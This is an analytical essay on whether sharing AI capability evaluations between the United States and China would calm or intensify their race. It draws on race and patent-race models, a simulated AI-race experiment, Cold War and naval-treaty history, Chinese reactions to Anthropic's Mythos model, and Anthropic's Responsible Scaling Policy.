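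Stafford and colleagues assume throughout that both sides know the gap, so their model can't show whether revealing it makes matters better or worse. It does give reason to doubt that revealing a large lead is always calming. Suppose an evaluation shows that China is nine months behind. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, that could let American developers take more care. In Stafford and colleagues' model, it could instead lead China to gamble on its own AI systems, if they were good enough and Chinese leaders thought an American victory would be nearly as bad as a disaster. A gap of three years might be safer, because China's systems would have too little chance of winning to justify the gamble.

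Sharing only safety methods can also backfire in these models, because a state that was holding back a technology may decide to use it once it becomes safer. In one low-enmity example, states never use their most powerful versions of the technology when the risk of each use is above about 20 per cent, but use them at every stage when it is below about 17 per cent. A safety method that cut the risk from 21 to 16 per cent could therefore make a disaster more likely overall. Once states are already using their riskiest technology, any safety improvement helps.

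The gap also affects whether the two states can make a deal. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, model an agreement in which the leader shares some of its technology and the trailing state stops pursuing the most dangerous kind. They find that when the rewards for finishing first are high, such a deal can prevent a race only if the gap is neither too small nor too large. Knowing the gap might help governments judge whether a deal is worth proposing. But a test that showed a very large American lead could also persuade Washington that it didn't need to share anything.

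### Knowing whether a rival has stopped

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if he knew that all his competitors would pause too. Amodei agreed, but said an agreement to pause would be very hard to enforce. A developer that would pause only if its rival did needs to know whether the rival has paused, even if it already knows how capable the rival is.

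In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model a technology race between two firms and suggest that the model may also apply to countries such as the United States and China. Each firm's technology improves at a steady rate until the firm stops for good. A firm earns more as its own technology improves and less as its rival's does. While either firm is still advancing, a disaster could end all earnings for both. Once the technology is dangerous enough, each firm would prefer to stop if the other did.

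Fudenberg and Koh use "transparency" to mean how quickly one firm finds out that the other has stopped. If it finds out immediately, and each firm knows that the other is rational, neither goes far into the dangerous range, because a firm can stop first knowing that its rival will see this and stop too. If the news takes too long, both firms may continue forever because each expects the other to, which makes a disaster certain in the model.

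Faster news always helps if the firms trust each other to be rational, but it can do harm if each suspects that the other might be a "crazy" type that never stops. The firms could still agree to stop together on a certain date, but each would be tempted to continue until it had confirmed that the other had stopped. Faster news makes waiting for confirmation less risky because the firm spends less time in danger, but if both firms wait, neither stops.

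Fudenberg and Koh illustrate this with a numerical example that uses arbitrary units of time. When news takes two units on average to arrive, their formulas give different results depending on how likely each firm thinks the other is to be rational. If each puts that chance below about 9 per cent, both race forever. Between 9 and 17 per cent, they may stop at once or never stop. Above 17 per cent, rational firms will probably stop. If each puts it at 50 per cent, the probability that two rational firms race forever is at most about 4 per cent.

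In this example, faster news does harm only when trust is low. If each firm thinks there is about an 8 per cent chance that the other is rational, stopping together is possible when news takes more than about 2.3 units of time to arrive. It becomes impossible as news speeds up, and rational firms can be expected to stop again only when the delay falls below about 0.6.

Those trust levels are low because the example assumes that disaster is very likely. Disasters occur at twice the rate at which a firm's earnings grow from improving its technology. If the disaster rate were only 10 per cent higher than the growth rate, the same formulas imply that no firm would stop unless there were at least about a 44 per cent chance that its rival was rational. Governments that disagree about how dangerous AI is could easily disagree about whether they trust each other enough to stop.

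A series of test score exchanges might provide this kind of transparency if the tests included unreleased models and the scores stopped rising, but a single exchange would not. With an exchange every six months, a government would wait an average of three months after its rival stopped before the next results could show it. It might need several more sets of results to be sure, since a laboratory can also fail to improve despite trying hard.

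### Applying the models to AI

Governments can't choose the safest option in Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which nobody knows even their own capability. In 2013 they thought this roughly described AI research, because developers knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. Developers now test their own models before release, and they couldn't safely stop. For the United States and China, the useful comparison is between private information, where each knows only its own capability, and public information, where each also knows the other's.

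That comparison depends heavily on decisiveness, m, which nobody has measured for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues say it is hard to quantify and suggest looking at how confident developers sound about future progress. They expect m to be high when a new technology builds on an existing one, and low when researchers have to search through many ideas to find one that works. AI has some of both, so the side with more chips has a fairly reliable advantage if better models come mainly from using more computing power with known methods, but a trailing laboratory could get ahead if they come from new methods.

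Shared evaluations could change how decisive the two governments think the race is. Scores that rose steadily with computing power would suggest that progress was predictable, and both sides might then expect a small lead to decide the race. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, disclosure is most dangerous when both sides believe this. Enmity is no easier to measure than decisiveness, and officials in both countries have reasons to exaggerate or hide it.

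In their forum summary, Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that leading AI laboratories published results about their systems' capabilities while still investing heavily in safety, contrary to what Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts. They take this as a reason to include luck in models of races. They also warn readers against relying too much on any one model, including their own.

The two models that compare private with public information also treat capability as fixed. In these models, a state that learns it is behind can take fewer precautions, but it can't buy more chips, hire more researchers or raise its budget. They therefore cover corner-cutting but not acceleration, which is what many opponents of disclosure fear most. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) removes this restriction by letting developers buy computing power and divide it between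 safety and performance. But every developer in its main model is fully informed about the others, so the model can't show whether disclosure makes a state spend more. Models in which effort responds to the gap address that question more directly.

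## How a trailing state responds to confirmed inferiority

Suppose a shared evaluation shows Beijing that its best model is a year behind the best American one. Beijing could take fewer precautions, but it could also raise its AI budget, steal the American model, ask for a deal or accept second place.

### What a trailing state can do

| Response | What it might mean in AI | What would favour it |
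| --- | --- | --- |
| Accelerate | Buying more chips and hiring more researchers | The gap looks closable, and the state has money, chips and people to spare |
| Cut corners | Releasing models after less safety testing | The gap is small enough for a few saved weeks to matter, or the leader's victory looks disastrous |
| Copy or steal | Training on the leader's outputs, or taking its model weights | The leader's models are easy to reach and the punishment is light |
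| Offset | Building something cheaper that cancels the advantage, such as better network defences | The advantage depends on a weakness the state can fix |
| Sabotage | A cyberattack on the leader's data centres | Time is running out, and an attack is likely to work and hard to trace |
| Bargain | Offering restraint in return for chips or access to models | The leader wants something too, and each side can check that the other keeps its word |
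| Give up | Using other countries' models instead of building the best ones | The gap looks permanent and second place looks survivable |

A government can choose several of these responses at once, and different parts of it may choose differently. Its intelligence service might be stealing model weights while its diplomats ask for a deal, but the leading state will be less willing to bargain if it discovers the theft. Other responses work well together, since a state that is visibly catching up can ask for more in negotiations.

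### Why a laggard might drop out

Economists have studied the choice between accelerating and giving up in models of patent races, where companies spend money on research and only the first to finish gets the patent.

Suppose two companies, A and B, want a patent worth $100 million. Each can complete one step of the research a month for $10 million. A has four steps left and B has five. If both keep working, A will finish after four months, and B will have spent $40 million without getting the patent. B should therefore stop today, even though it is only a month behind, because it has no way to catch up.

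*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) shows that an arbitrarily small head start can drive a rival out, as long as the rival can't leapfrog, meaning overtake the leader. If B, the trailing company, had a 50 per cent chance of overtaking A, it would stay in, because its expected winnings would be $50 million and it would spend at most $40 million.

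A trailing side can also leapfrog the leader through secrecy. If the leader sees the trailing side's spending only after a delay, the trailing side can work at double speed for a while and draw ahead before the leader responds. If the leader sees the spending at once, it can speed up too, and the trailing side has little reason to try. Fudenberg and colleagues found that poor monitoring keeps both companies racing for this reason. Giving the leader better information about the trailing side would then discourage the trailing side, but an exchange in which only the leader showed its results would not have the same effect.

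Christopher Harris and John Vickers developed similar models in the 1980s. In their 1987 version, where progress depends partly on luck, the leader works harder than the follower, and both work harder as the gap narrows. Acceleration therefore follows much the same pattern as corner-cutting in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, with the fiercest competition when the two sides know they are close.

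States differ from companies in ways that make them less likely to drop out. One is enmity, which gives a state a reason to stop its rival from winning as well as to win itself. Suppose B would lose $100 million of its existing business if A got the patent. Overtaking A would now be worth $200 million to B, so B would keep going with any chance above 20 per cent instead of 40. A government that dreads an American or Chinese victory would accept a low chance of success for the same reason. A second-best AI system is also still useful, unlike a second-best patent application, which is usually worth nothing. A state that had given up on first place might therefore go on spending heavily.

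A trailing competitor may not know whether the goal can be reached. In *Designing Dynamic Contests*, Bimpikis, Ehsani and Mostagir (2019) study an innovation race in which participants learn about this from their own work and from each other's progress. News that a rival has advanced encourages participants because success looks more feasible, but it also discourages them because the rival is now more likely to win. The organiser wants the innovation, so it has to time its announcements to keep laggards working. Two governments that wanted a slower race would instead welcome an announcement that made a laggard slacken. But the encouraging effect is probably strong in AI, where nobody can patent a capability and shut the others out.

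### An experiment on falling behind

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a simulated AI race. They recruited 471 people online, and 340 completed the experiment. Participants played in pairs, each in the role of a company, and chose between Safe and Unsafe development in every round. Safe moved them forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also earned them 1.4 more points per round, whatever the other player did. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20 per cent chance of ending it. The player in front at the end won 100 points.

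Playing Unsafe risked a setback that wiped out a player's earnings from the race. The probability of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. Between rounds, each player could see the other's last choice, earnings, accumulated risk and position.

Fernández Domingos and Han had registered two main predictions in advance, and the data supported neither. People facing a maximum risk of 90 per cent played Unsafe about as often as those facing 60 per cent, and a person's general taste for risk did not predict their choices. People in the 10 per cent group, which the researchers added later, did play Unsafe somewhat more often, by about a third of a standard deviation. (A chart caption gives the opposite direction, apparently by mistake.)

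The result in the title comes from a later, exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. In the fullest statistical model, when both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was behind raised their odds of choosing Unsafe next by about 34 per cent. A player who would otherwise have chosen Unsafe half the time would choose it about 57 per cent of the time when one step behind.

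This evidence is weak. Race position has a statistically significant main effect in only one of the four models that include it, and only narrowly (p = 0.048). In the two simpler models, being behind is associated with slightly less Unsafe play, if anything. Even in the fullest model, the effect depends on the player's last choice. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those in front were estimated to be slightly more likely to choose it again than those behind.

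The other player's behaviour mattered much more. In one of the simpler models, a player whose opponent had just chosen Unsafe had about 2.4 times the odds of doing the same, which would raise a 50 per cent chance to about 70 per cent. If governments behave similarly, a rival's carelessness may provoke them more than its lead does. That would be a reason to share evidence of precautions, either alongside scores or instead of them.

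The rules of the game may also have pushed trailing players towards risk. A setback could affect only a player who won or tied, so someone who expected to lose had little to fear from playing Unsafe. A trailing state has no such protection, because its AI system can still damage its own hospitals and banks.

The participants were individuals playing for small sums, and nearly half were from South Africa. They couldn't raise their budgets, steal, negotiate or leave. They also always knew who was ahead, so the experiment didn't test how players respond when they first find out. To test that, researchers would have to compare these races with races in which the positions stayed hidden.

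### The Soviet Union after October 1961

In October 1961 the United States publicly told the Soviet Union that it was behind. US intelligence had just sharply lowered its estimate of the number of Soviet missiles, and the two countries were in a dangerous dispute over Berlin. President Kennedy's administration wanted to show that it would not yield to Soviet boasts. On 21 October, Deputy Secretary of Defense Roswell Gilpatric told a meeting of business leaders in Virginia that the United States could do at least as much damage after a Soviet surprise attack as the Soviet Union could do by striking first. He listed 600 heavy bombers, 96 missiles on submarines at sea and dozens of land-based intercontinental missiles.

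Soviet leaders already knew how few missiles they had. Dean Rusk, the Secretary of State, remarked the day after Gilpatric's speech that Khrushchev knew the Americans were strong. Soviet leaders learned from the speech that Washington had seen through their bluff and was willing to say so publicly. Khrushchev had been exaggerating his missile force to win concessions, and he could no longer do so.

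The immediate Soviet reaction was defiant. Two days later, Defence Minister Rodion Malinovsky told a Communist Party congress that the threat did not frighten the Soviet Union. On 30 October the Soviet Union exploded the largest nuclear bomb ever tested. But Khrushchev had announced that test on 17 October, before Gilpatric spoke, in the same speech in which he dropped his deadline for a settlement on Berlin.

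In May 1962, seven months after the speech, Khrushchev proposed secretly putting nuclear missiles in Cuba. The plan called for 40 launchers for medium- and intermediate-range missiles, which the Soviet Union could make in large numbers. Placing them in Cuba would have roughly doubled the number of Soviet missiles that could reach much of the United States. This was an offsetting response, and much quicker than building an equal force of intercontinental missiles. The Americans discovered the missiles that October, and the two countries came close to nuclear war.

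Khrushchev's memoirs partly support the idea that inferiority drove this decision, because he wrote that the missiles would have evened out the balance of power. But he gave the defence of Cuba as his main reason, and the United States had backed an invasion of the island by Cuban exiles in April 1961. He also resented the American missiles in Turkey. In early 1962, Soviet commanders told him that their newest intercontinental missile took far too long to prepare for launch, compared with the American Minuteman, which would have worried him whether or not Gilpatric had spoken.

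The missile gap itself was probably a stronger motive than its disclosure. Gilpatric's speech may still have contributed by ruling out the easiest response, which was to keep bluffing. A state that can no longer bluff has to find real missiles, accept its weakness or make a deal.

Evidence that the speech caused the later Soviet build-up is weaker still. The Soviet Union authorised a large new missile in the spring of 1962 and a smaller one, later deployed in the hundreds, in 1963. By about 1970 it had more land-based intercontinental missiles than the United States. After the Cuban crisis, the Soviet diplomat Vasily Kuznetsov reportedly told an American negotiator that the United States would never be able to do this to his country again, but he was referring to the forced withdrawal of the missiles, not to the speech. The United States was also building hundreds of missiles during these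 years, which gave Moscow a good reason to build more even if nobody had announced the gap. Khrushchev had already suspended planned troop cuts and raised military spending in July 1961, three months before Gilpatric spoke.

### Japan accepts a smaller fleet

Japan accepted naval inferiority at the Washington Conference of 1921–22. The United States, Britain and Japan were all building expensive battleships. On the opening day, the American Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, proposed that all three stop building and scrap many of the ships they had. Japan would keep six tons of battleships for every ten in each of the American and British fleets, although Japanese naval experts wanted seven.

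Navy Minister Kato Tomosaburo, who led the delegation, accepted six. The navy was taking close to a third of Japan's national budget, and he argued that Japan could not fight a war without money that only the United States could lend. In return, the United States agreed not to build new fortifications in the Philippines or on Guam, which made it much harder for the larger American fleet to fight near Japan. American codebreakers had read Tokyo's instructions to its delegates, so Hughes knew the delegates could settle for six if he held out.

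Several conditions made this easier than it would be in AI. Battleships are hard to hide, so all three countries already knew roughly how large the others' fleets were. The leaders had to stop building too, so Japan was accepting a fixed ratio rather than a widening gap. Japan could also survive being behind, since a smaller fleet could still defend its home waters.

Even so, Japan still competed by putting more effort into cruisers, submarines and aircraft, whose total numbers the treaty did not limit. In 1934, after opponents of the ratio had come to dominate the navy, Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty, and the limits ended in 1936 after about fourteen years.

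### China's reaction to Mythos

The closest thing to confirmed inferiority in AI came from a company announcement. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, which it described as very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic did not put the model on general sale. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, which did not include China, it gave selected organisations access so that they could strengthen their defences.

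Most Chinese commentators believed Anthropic's claims about the model. ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, a collection of translated Chinese reactions from that month, found few observers who loudly doubted them. One article for start-up founders called it an illusion to think that Chinese companies would soon catch up. It argued that trailing laboratories had been learning from the best models on sale, and that if the leaders stopped selling those models, their rivals could no longer copy them and would struggle even to learn how they worked.

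Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the US State Department under President Biden, said many Chinese technologists were impressed "to the point of despair". He told the Los Angeles Times in May that the heads of top Chinese laboratories had complained, even before Mythos, of too little computing power, and that some had said they might never catch up. His account was secondhand, and he wanted Washington to bargain hard. If he was right, though, some of the people best placed to judge the gap were close to the point at which a company would drop out of a patent race.

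Chinese public debate moved towards building an equivalent to Mythos. In June, the Chinese commentary *Anthropic发布最强模型Mythos 宣称太危险仅对部分机构开放授权* (Huxiu, 2026) acknowledged that China had no publicly known system at that level and concluded that the country had to master the hardest underlying technologies itself. It gave as much weight to who controlled access as to what the model could do, noting that even British banks needed approval from Anthropic and the US government.

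Later that month Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the Chinese security company 360, compared Mythos to a nuclear weapon and called for a Chinese version that could deter its use. *Mutually assured disruption?* (Shen, 2026) reports his complaint that American organisations could scan Chinese systems for flaws while China could not look at the model. In the terms of the race models, he had a fair idea of the capability gap and was objecting to one-sided information about the weaknesses in China's networks.

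According to The Decoder's *Chinese cybersecurity firm builds AI tools to rival Mythos*, Zhou estimated that Chinese models were 20 to 30 per cent behind the best Western ones and said his company was making up the difference by combining weaker models with security expertise and automated tools. The company claimed that one of its tools had found 3,432 flaws, but nobody outside the company has tested this. Zhou sells such products, so he gains from making the threat look large and his products look effective.

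Other Chinese developers were more confident. Tang Jie, the founder of Z.ai, expected a Mythos-class Chinese model before the first quarter of 2027. NDTV's *China's New AI Cybersecurity Tool On Par With Anthropic's Mythos* reported that security researchers thought Z.ai's GLM-5.2 could already match Mythos at finding software flaws, though it trailed American models in many other areas. If so, within about three months China had largely closed the gap on the one skill that caused the alarm. Chinese developers may have sped up after the announcement, or their work may already have been well advanced.

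Chinese officials took longer to respond in public. In August, people familiar with their thinking said the officials were worried that Mythos could be an offensive weapon and wanted to know why Anthropic denied China ordinary access, according to The Business Times' *China is getting more anxious about Mythos ahead of Trump-Xi meeting*. The officials were preparing countermeasures in case Washington acted against Chinese AI companies, but they also wanted a "win-win" approach at the coming talks.

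In September Chen Yixin, China's Minister of State Security, published an article on AI in an official magazine. He named Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as examples of new cyber threats, according to Infobae's *El máximo jefe de espionaje de China advierte de los peligros* (2026). He described AI as a new arena for rivalry between major powers and called for self-reliance and mobilising resources across the country, according to Cowhig's translation, *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (2026). China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reported that he also wanted more research on chips and software. These proposals are mostly meant to speed up AI development, but Chen also wanted faster legislation and closer monitoring of AI risks. Nothing in the article suggests that Beijing plans to give up precautions to gain speed.

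Chen's article shows that five months after the announcement, one of China's most powerful security officials was citing American models to argue for more effort at home. Many of these policies are older than Mythos, so the article can't show that the model caused them.

### Copying

American officials believe that Chinese developers are also copying. They complain most about distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of a better one. In April 2026 a White House memo accused Chinese actors of doing this on an industrial scale, but did not accuse Beijing of approving it. Three US security agencies made similar accusations in September. China's Commerce Ministry called them groundless and said that many AI companies used distillation, according to WYSO's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

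Distillation means training on the better model's outputs, so a shared evaluation would do little to help it unless Chinese testers could put many questions to the American model themselves. The scores could still show which capabilities were worth copying once the model went on sale.

### The limits on open models

Chinese companies have usually published their models' weights, but Beijing is also moving towards keeping the most capable models closed and available only to approved users, according to *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026). MacCarthy attributes this partly to a fear that the United States could use the models to attack Chinese networks. In August a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster proposed releasing future models in tiers based on capability and risk.

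Beijing has also told Chinese users to remove Anthropic's models, citing security flaws that would allow American surveillance. The two restrictions reduce what each country can learn from ordinary use of the other's technology. If China closes its best models, American testers can no longer download and measure them, and Washington will know less about the gap. A trailing state that hides its progress can also catch up unnoticed more easily, which in the patent-race models is a reason to stay in the race.

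### Separating the gap from the chip controls

Learning about the gap is only one of the pressures on China. Washington has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and those restrictions might have led Beijing to do much of what it has done since April 2026 even if Mythos had never existed.

China's chip programme is the clearest example. China set up a national investment fund for its chip industry in 2014, eight years before the broad American controls and twelve before Mythos. The controls gave China a stronger reason to spend, because a country that depends on foreign chips can suddenly lose its supply. Knowledge of the gap in AI models can't have started the programme, though it may have added urgency.

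China's weak orders for Nvidia's H200 chips also suggest that it is responding to the export controls. In January 2026 the US Commerce Department said it would consider licences for certain advanced chips case by case (Global Times, 2026). If Chinese leaders cared only about closing the gap quickly, they would want every chip the licences allowed, because their laboratories are short of computing power. Buying fewer makes more sense if they fear a later cut-off and want to give Chinese chipmakers a guaranteed market. Bessent blamed the weak orders on China's effort to make its own chips, which would mean giving up some speed now for independence later. The conditions attached to the licences may also have put buyers off.

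The news about Mythos better explains the new tools for finding software flaws, since Zhou named Mythos as the reason China couldn't wait. But Anthropic also kept Mythos out of Chinese hands when it announced what the model could do, so Chinese commentators learned on the same day that they were behind and that they were shut out. Nobody can say how they would have reacted to learning only that they were behind.

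Export controls also limit how a trailing state can respond. A country that can't buy enough chips can't accelerate simply by spending more, so it has more reason to copy, to make its models more efficient or to look for an offset like Zhou's. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told WYSO that Beijing's obvious question about American proposals was what cooperation on safety would look like while Washington was restricting its access to computing power. If the United States shared a test result showing that China was far behind, Chinese officials could reasonably reply that American policy was one of the causes.

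### Offers that look like traps

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. American delegates met this suspicion at the two countries' first official talks on AI, in Geneva in 2024. The Chinese side dismissed their concerns about runaway AI as theoretical and turned the conversation to export controls. Despite this suspicion, the two countries agreed that November to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

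Chinese reactions to Amodei's September essay on pacing AI development fit Sullivan's account. China Daily argued that one aim of the American companies' proposals was "to blunt China's AI advance", according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*. In an article published the day after the essay, Chen warned that countries ahead in AI might use national security as a reason to impose controls and monopolise standards, according to The Business Times' *China spy chief warns of AI risks as Anthropic CEO urges brakes*.

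The suspicion extends to people who build AI models. Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, translated a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who expects AI to match his own specialist skills within a year. Liu keeps working because he thinks other companies would build the technology anyway, and because he strongly objects to Anthropic controlling the most advanced AI. Responses on Chinese technology forums were overwhelmingly sympathetic. His post illustrates the effect of enmity in the race models, since he dislikes the likely consequences of the race but thinks letting this rival win would be worse.

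The Los Angeles Times suggested that Beijing could claim to be behind to win concessions. It compared this with earlier agreements, such as the one on China's entry into the World Trade Organization, which Washington now believes put American companies at a disadvantage. An official evaluation that confirmed the gap would make such a claim easier to support. The leader would then be making concessions, perhaps by supplying chips, because of a result it had hoped would discourage its rival.

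### Whether China thinks it can catch up

The patent-race models and the Japanese case suggest that a trailing state is most likely to stop competing when it can't overtake the leader and can live with second place. If McGuire is right that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, the first condition doesn't hold. He thinks this makes cooperation harder to negotiate, though talks could still help both governments understand the risks.

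Published Chinese estimates mostly support him. The Global Times reported in November that the top American model had led by only 2.7 per cent in one popular ranking in March. Zhou estimated 20 to 30 per cent, and Tang expected China to reach the Mythos level within months. These estimates measure different things, but the gap doesn't look hopeless in any of them. Remler's account of despair at Mythos is contrary evidence, but the laboratory heads he mentioned were complaining about a lack of computing power, which the Chinese government is trying to fix.

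A shared evaluation would be most likely to change Chinese policy if it contradicted these estimates. A result showing a gap of several years might persuade some officials to concentrate on applications, where China already puts much of its effort. Others would probably suspect Washington of rigging the test. A gap of a few months would confirm what Chinese leaders already seem to believe and give them little reason to slow down.

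## Whether a confirmed lead emboldens or restrains the leader

If a shared test shows that China is a year behind, American officials also learn that they are a year ahead. They could let their laboratories spend part of that year on safety, since China would still be behind when they finished. Or they could demand more from Beijing and come to see any agreement limiting AI as giving up an advantage. A government could also do both, taking more care over its own models while becoming harder to bargain with.

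### Spare time that the leader has to know about

Suppose an American laboratory wants three more months to test a new model, and the government will agree only if the United States stays ahead. Officials guess that China's best unreleased model is somewhere between a year behind and a month ahead. If they plan for the worst, they refuse the delay, and the laboratory releases its model at once. If a shared evaluation shows that the Chinese model is eight months behind, the laboratory can take its three months and still be about five months ahead.

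This spare time, or slack, is the best reason to think that a lead makes a leader safer. It is also a common reason for wanting secrecy, because a leader that hides its work keeps its lead for longer. But if both sides hide everything, the leader can't tell that it has time to spare, so it will hurry. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, too, a larger gap makes the leader more careful only if the leader knows how large it is.

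A leader can partly escape this problem by exchanging results while hiding its techniques. It could also withhold its own results, but a trailing state would then have little reason to share its scores, so the leader would probably have to show something in return.

A lead also gives the leader no slack if the rival can steal it. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought, argues that the American lead is close to illusory as long as China could take much of it overnight by stealing model weights or copying research secrets. A test could show that China is eight months behind, but not whether it is about to close that gap through theft.

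### Why a leader might press its advantage

In the earlier dispute over $100, a state with an even chance of winning would accept any settlement above $30. If it learned that its chance was really 90 per cent, it would hold out for at least $70. The weaker state would probably give way if it learned the same thing. Emboldening the leader may therefore lead to a settlement that the weaker state resents rather than to war.

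A leader also has more to lose from limits, because a ceiling on AI capability would stop the leader first while its rival continued to catch up. And a leader that values its position will want to prolong it, for instance by restricting what its rival can buy.

Nuclear weapons put some limits on what a state could do with a lead in AI. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon argues that AI will neither make a disarming first strike on a well-prepared nuclear power reliable nor provide a perfect defence against one. Even a state with an enormous lead could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival, though it could still press that rival over trade, territory or technology.

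### The United States with a nuclear lead

The United States was the only nuclear power from July 1945 until August 1949. It did not attack the Soviet Union, and within two years of the end of World War II it had cut its armed forces from about 12 million people to about 1.5 million. When the Soviet Union blocked the roads and railways into West Berlin in June 1948, President Truman supplied the city by air instead of forcing a way through. He also sent Britain B-29 bombers, the type that had dropped the atomic bombs on Japan, although the ones he sent could not carry atomic bombs.

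Truman's restraint is less striking than it looks, because the United States had only about 50 atomic bombs in mid-1948 and the Soviet army was by far the largest in Europe. The United States was also unwilling to give up its advantage. The Baruch Plan, which it presented to the United Nations in June 1946, would have put dangerous nuclear work everywhere under an international authority but let the United States keep its bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs banned first, and the plan failed.

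American leaders were more willing to accept limits that would preserve their lead. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to test nuclear weapons only underground. McNamara told senators that the treaty would slow Soviet progress and prolong American technical superiority, partly because the United States had more experience of underground testing. In January 1964, when the United States had several times as many missiles as the Soviet Union, President Johnson proposed freezing the number of long-range missiles and bombers. Moscow refused. The two countries first agreed to cap their missile launchers in 1972, after the Soviet Union had caught up.

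An American government sure of its lead in AI might behave in much the same way. It might support a ban on a dangerous kind of training that only American labs had learned to do without, but reject a general limit on AI development.

### Whether superiority wins crises

If a lead lets a state win confrontations, the state will have more reason to start them. Political scientists disagree about whether nuclear superiority let states win confrontations.

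Matthew Kroenig's *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013) examined 20 crises between nuclear powers. It divided them into 26 pairs of opponents and counted each side separately, giving 52 cases. The side with more warheads achieved its basic goals in 54 per cent of its cases, and the side with fewer did so in 15 per cent. Kroenig argues that a crisis is a contest in taking risks, and that the side with fewer weapons gives way sooner because a nuclear war, though terrible for both, would be worse for it.

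In the same journal issue, Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*. They collected more than 200 cases between 1918 and 2001 in which a state threatened force to make another state change its behaviour. Threats from nuclear powers succeeded about 20 per cent of the time, compared with about 32 per cent for other states. After allowing for other differences between the cases, they found no sign that nuclear weapons helped threats succeed. They argue that the weapons are of little use for seizing territory, and that using one would be so damaging to the attacker that few targets believe the threat.

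These studies measure different things. Kroenig compared nuclear powers with each other, which is closer to a contest between two advanced AI states. But 26 pairs from 20 crises is a small sample, and pairs from the same crisis are not independent. Sechser and Fuhrmann had many more cases, though most involved no nuclear rival. They also looked only at threats meant to change the status quo, so a lead that deterred an opponent would not appear in their results.

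Even the most famous case, the Cuban missile crisis, is hard to interpret. The Soviet Union withdrew its missiles in the face of a much larger American force, which suggests that superiority mattered, but Kennedy also promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. During the crisis, his senior military adviser, General Maxwell Taylor, cited the American strategic advantage as a reason not to be timid. But in 1982 McNamara, Rusk and four other former officials wrote that nuclear superiority had not been a critical factor, because a nuclear war would have been a catastrophe for both sides.

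Neither study tests whether superiority makes a state start more conflicts. Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller's *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* (2015) comes closer. It found that pairs of states in which only one had nuclear weapons were more prone to minor conflicts, but not to war. Bell and Miller suggest that states take on wider interests once they have nuclear weapons. Taking on wider interests is a milder form of emboldening than attacking, and perhaps a more likely one in AI.

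A lead in AI may also be easier to use than a nuclear lead. Sechser and Fuhrmann's explanation depends on how much a state would lose by carrying out a nuclear threat. A state with much better hacking models could disable one port or one bank, deny responsibility, and stop. Its threats might therefore be more believable, and the temptation to use an AI lead could be stronger than the nuclear record suggests.

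### Anthropic's condition for delay

Anthropic has written the slack argument into company policy. Until February 2026, it pledged to hold back models that it could not make safe enough, whatever its competitors did. The third version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced this pledge with commitments that depend on competitors. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

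One commitment applies if Anthropic has built, or is about to build, a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could double the speed of AI progress. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a "significant lead". A second commitment applies if all competitors with highly capable models have strong safety measures. Anthropic will then match those measures, and delay if it has to.

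These two cases leave a large gap. If a rival is close, or might be, and Anthropic can't confirm that the rival is careful, neither commitment requires a delay. Anthropic accepts that it often won't know which case applies. Under this policy, it has no obligation to wait when it doesn't know enough about its rivals, as the slack argument predicts.

A wording change in April softened this. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* keeps the lead condition but adds that the company would strongly consider pausing in other cases. That is a statement of intent, and Anthropic described the change as mostly a clarification.

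GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports another reason for the rewrite. Under the old policy, the company had an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a dangerous threshold, because doing so could have triggered a very costly response. The new condition may have a similar weakness, since Anthropic decides for itself whether its lead is significant. An exchange of results between Washington and Beijing could supply some of the missing evidence about Chinese developers, but it would not settle whether Anthropic has a significant lead, because its nearest competitors include OpenAI and Google.

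Companies sometimes claim to have given up part of a lead. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, a post by the blogger thezvi about Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), quotes Amodei's claim that Anthropic had given up "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for the sake of its mission. Thezvi thinks Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't.

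### How much time pacing would use

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, asked for much more time than one company could give. He wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger if developers spent it making models safe. He used "pacing" to mean giving companies time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators time to check them, without halting training.

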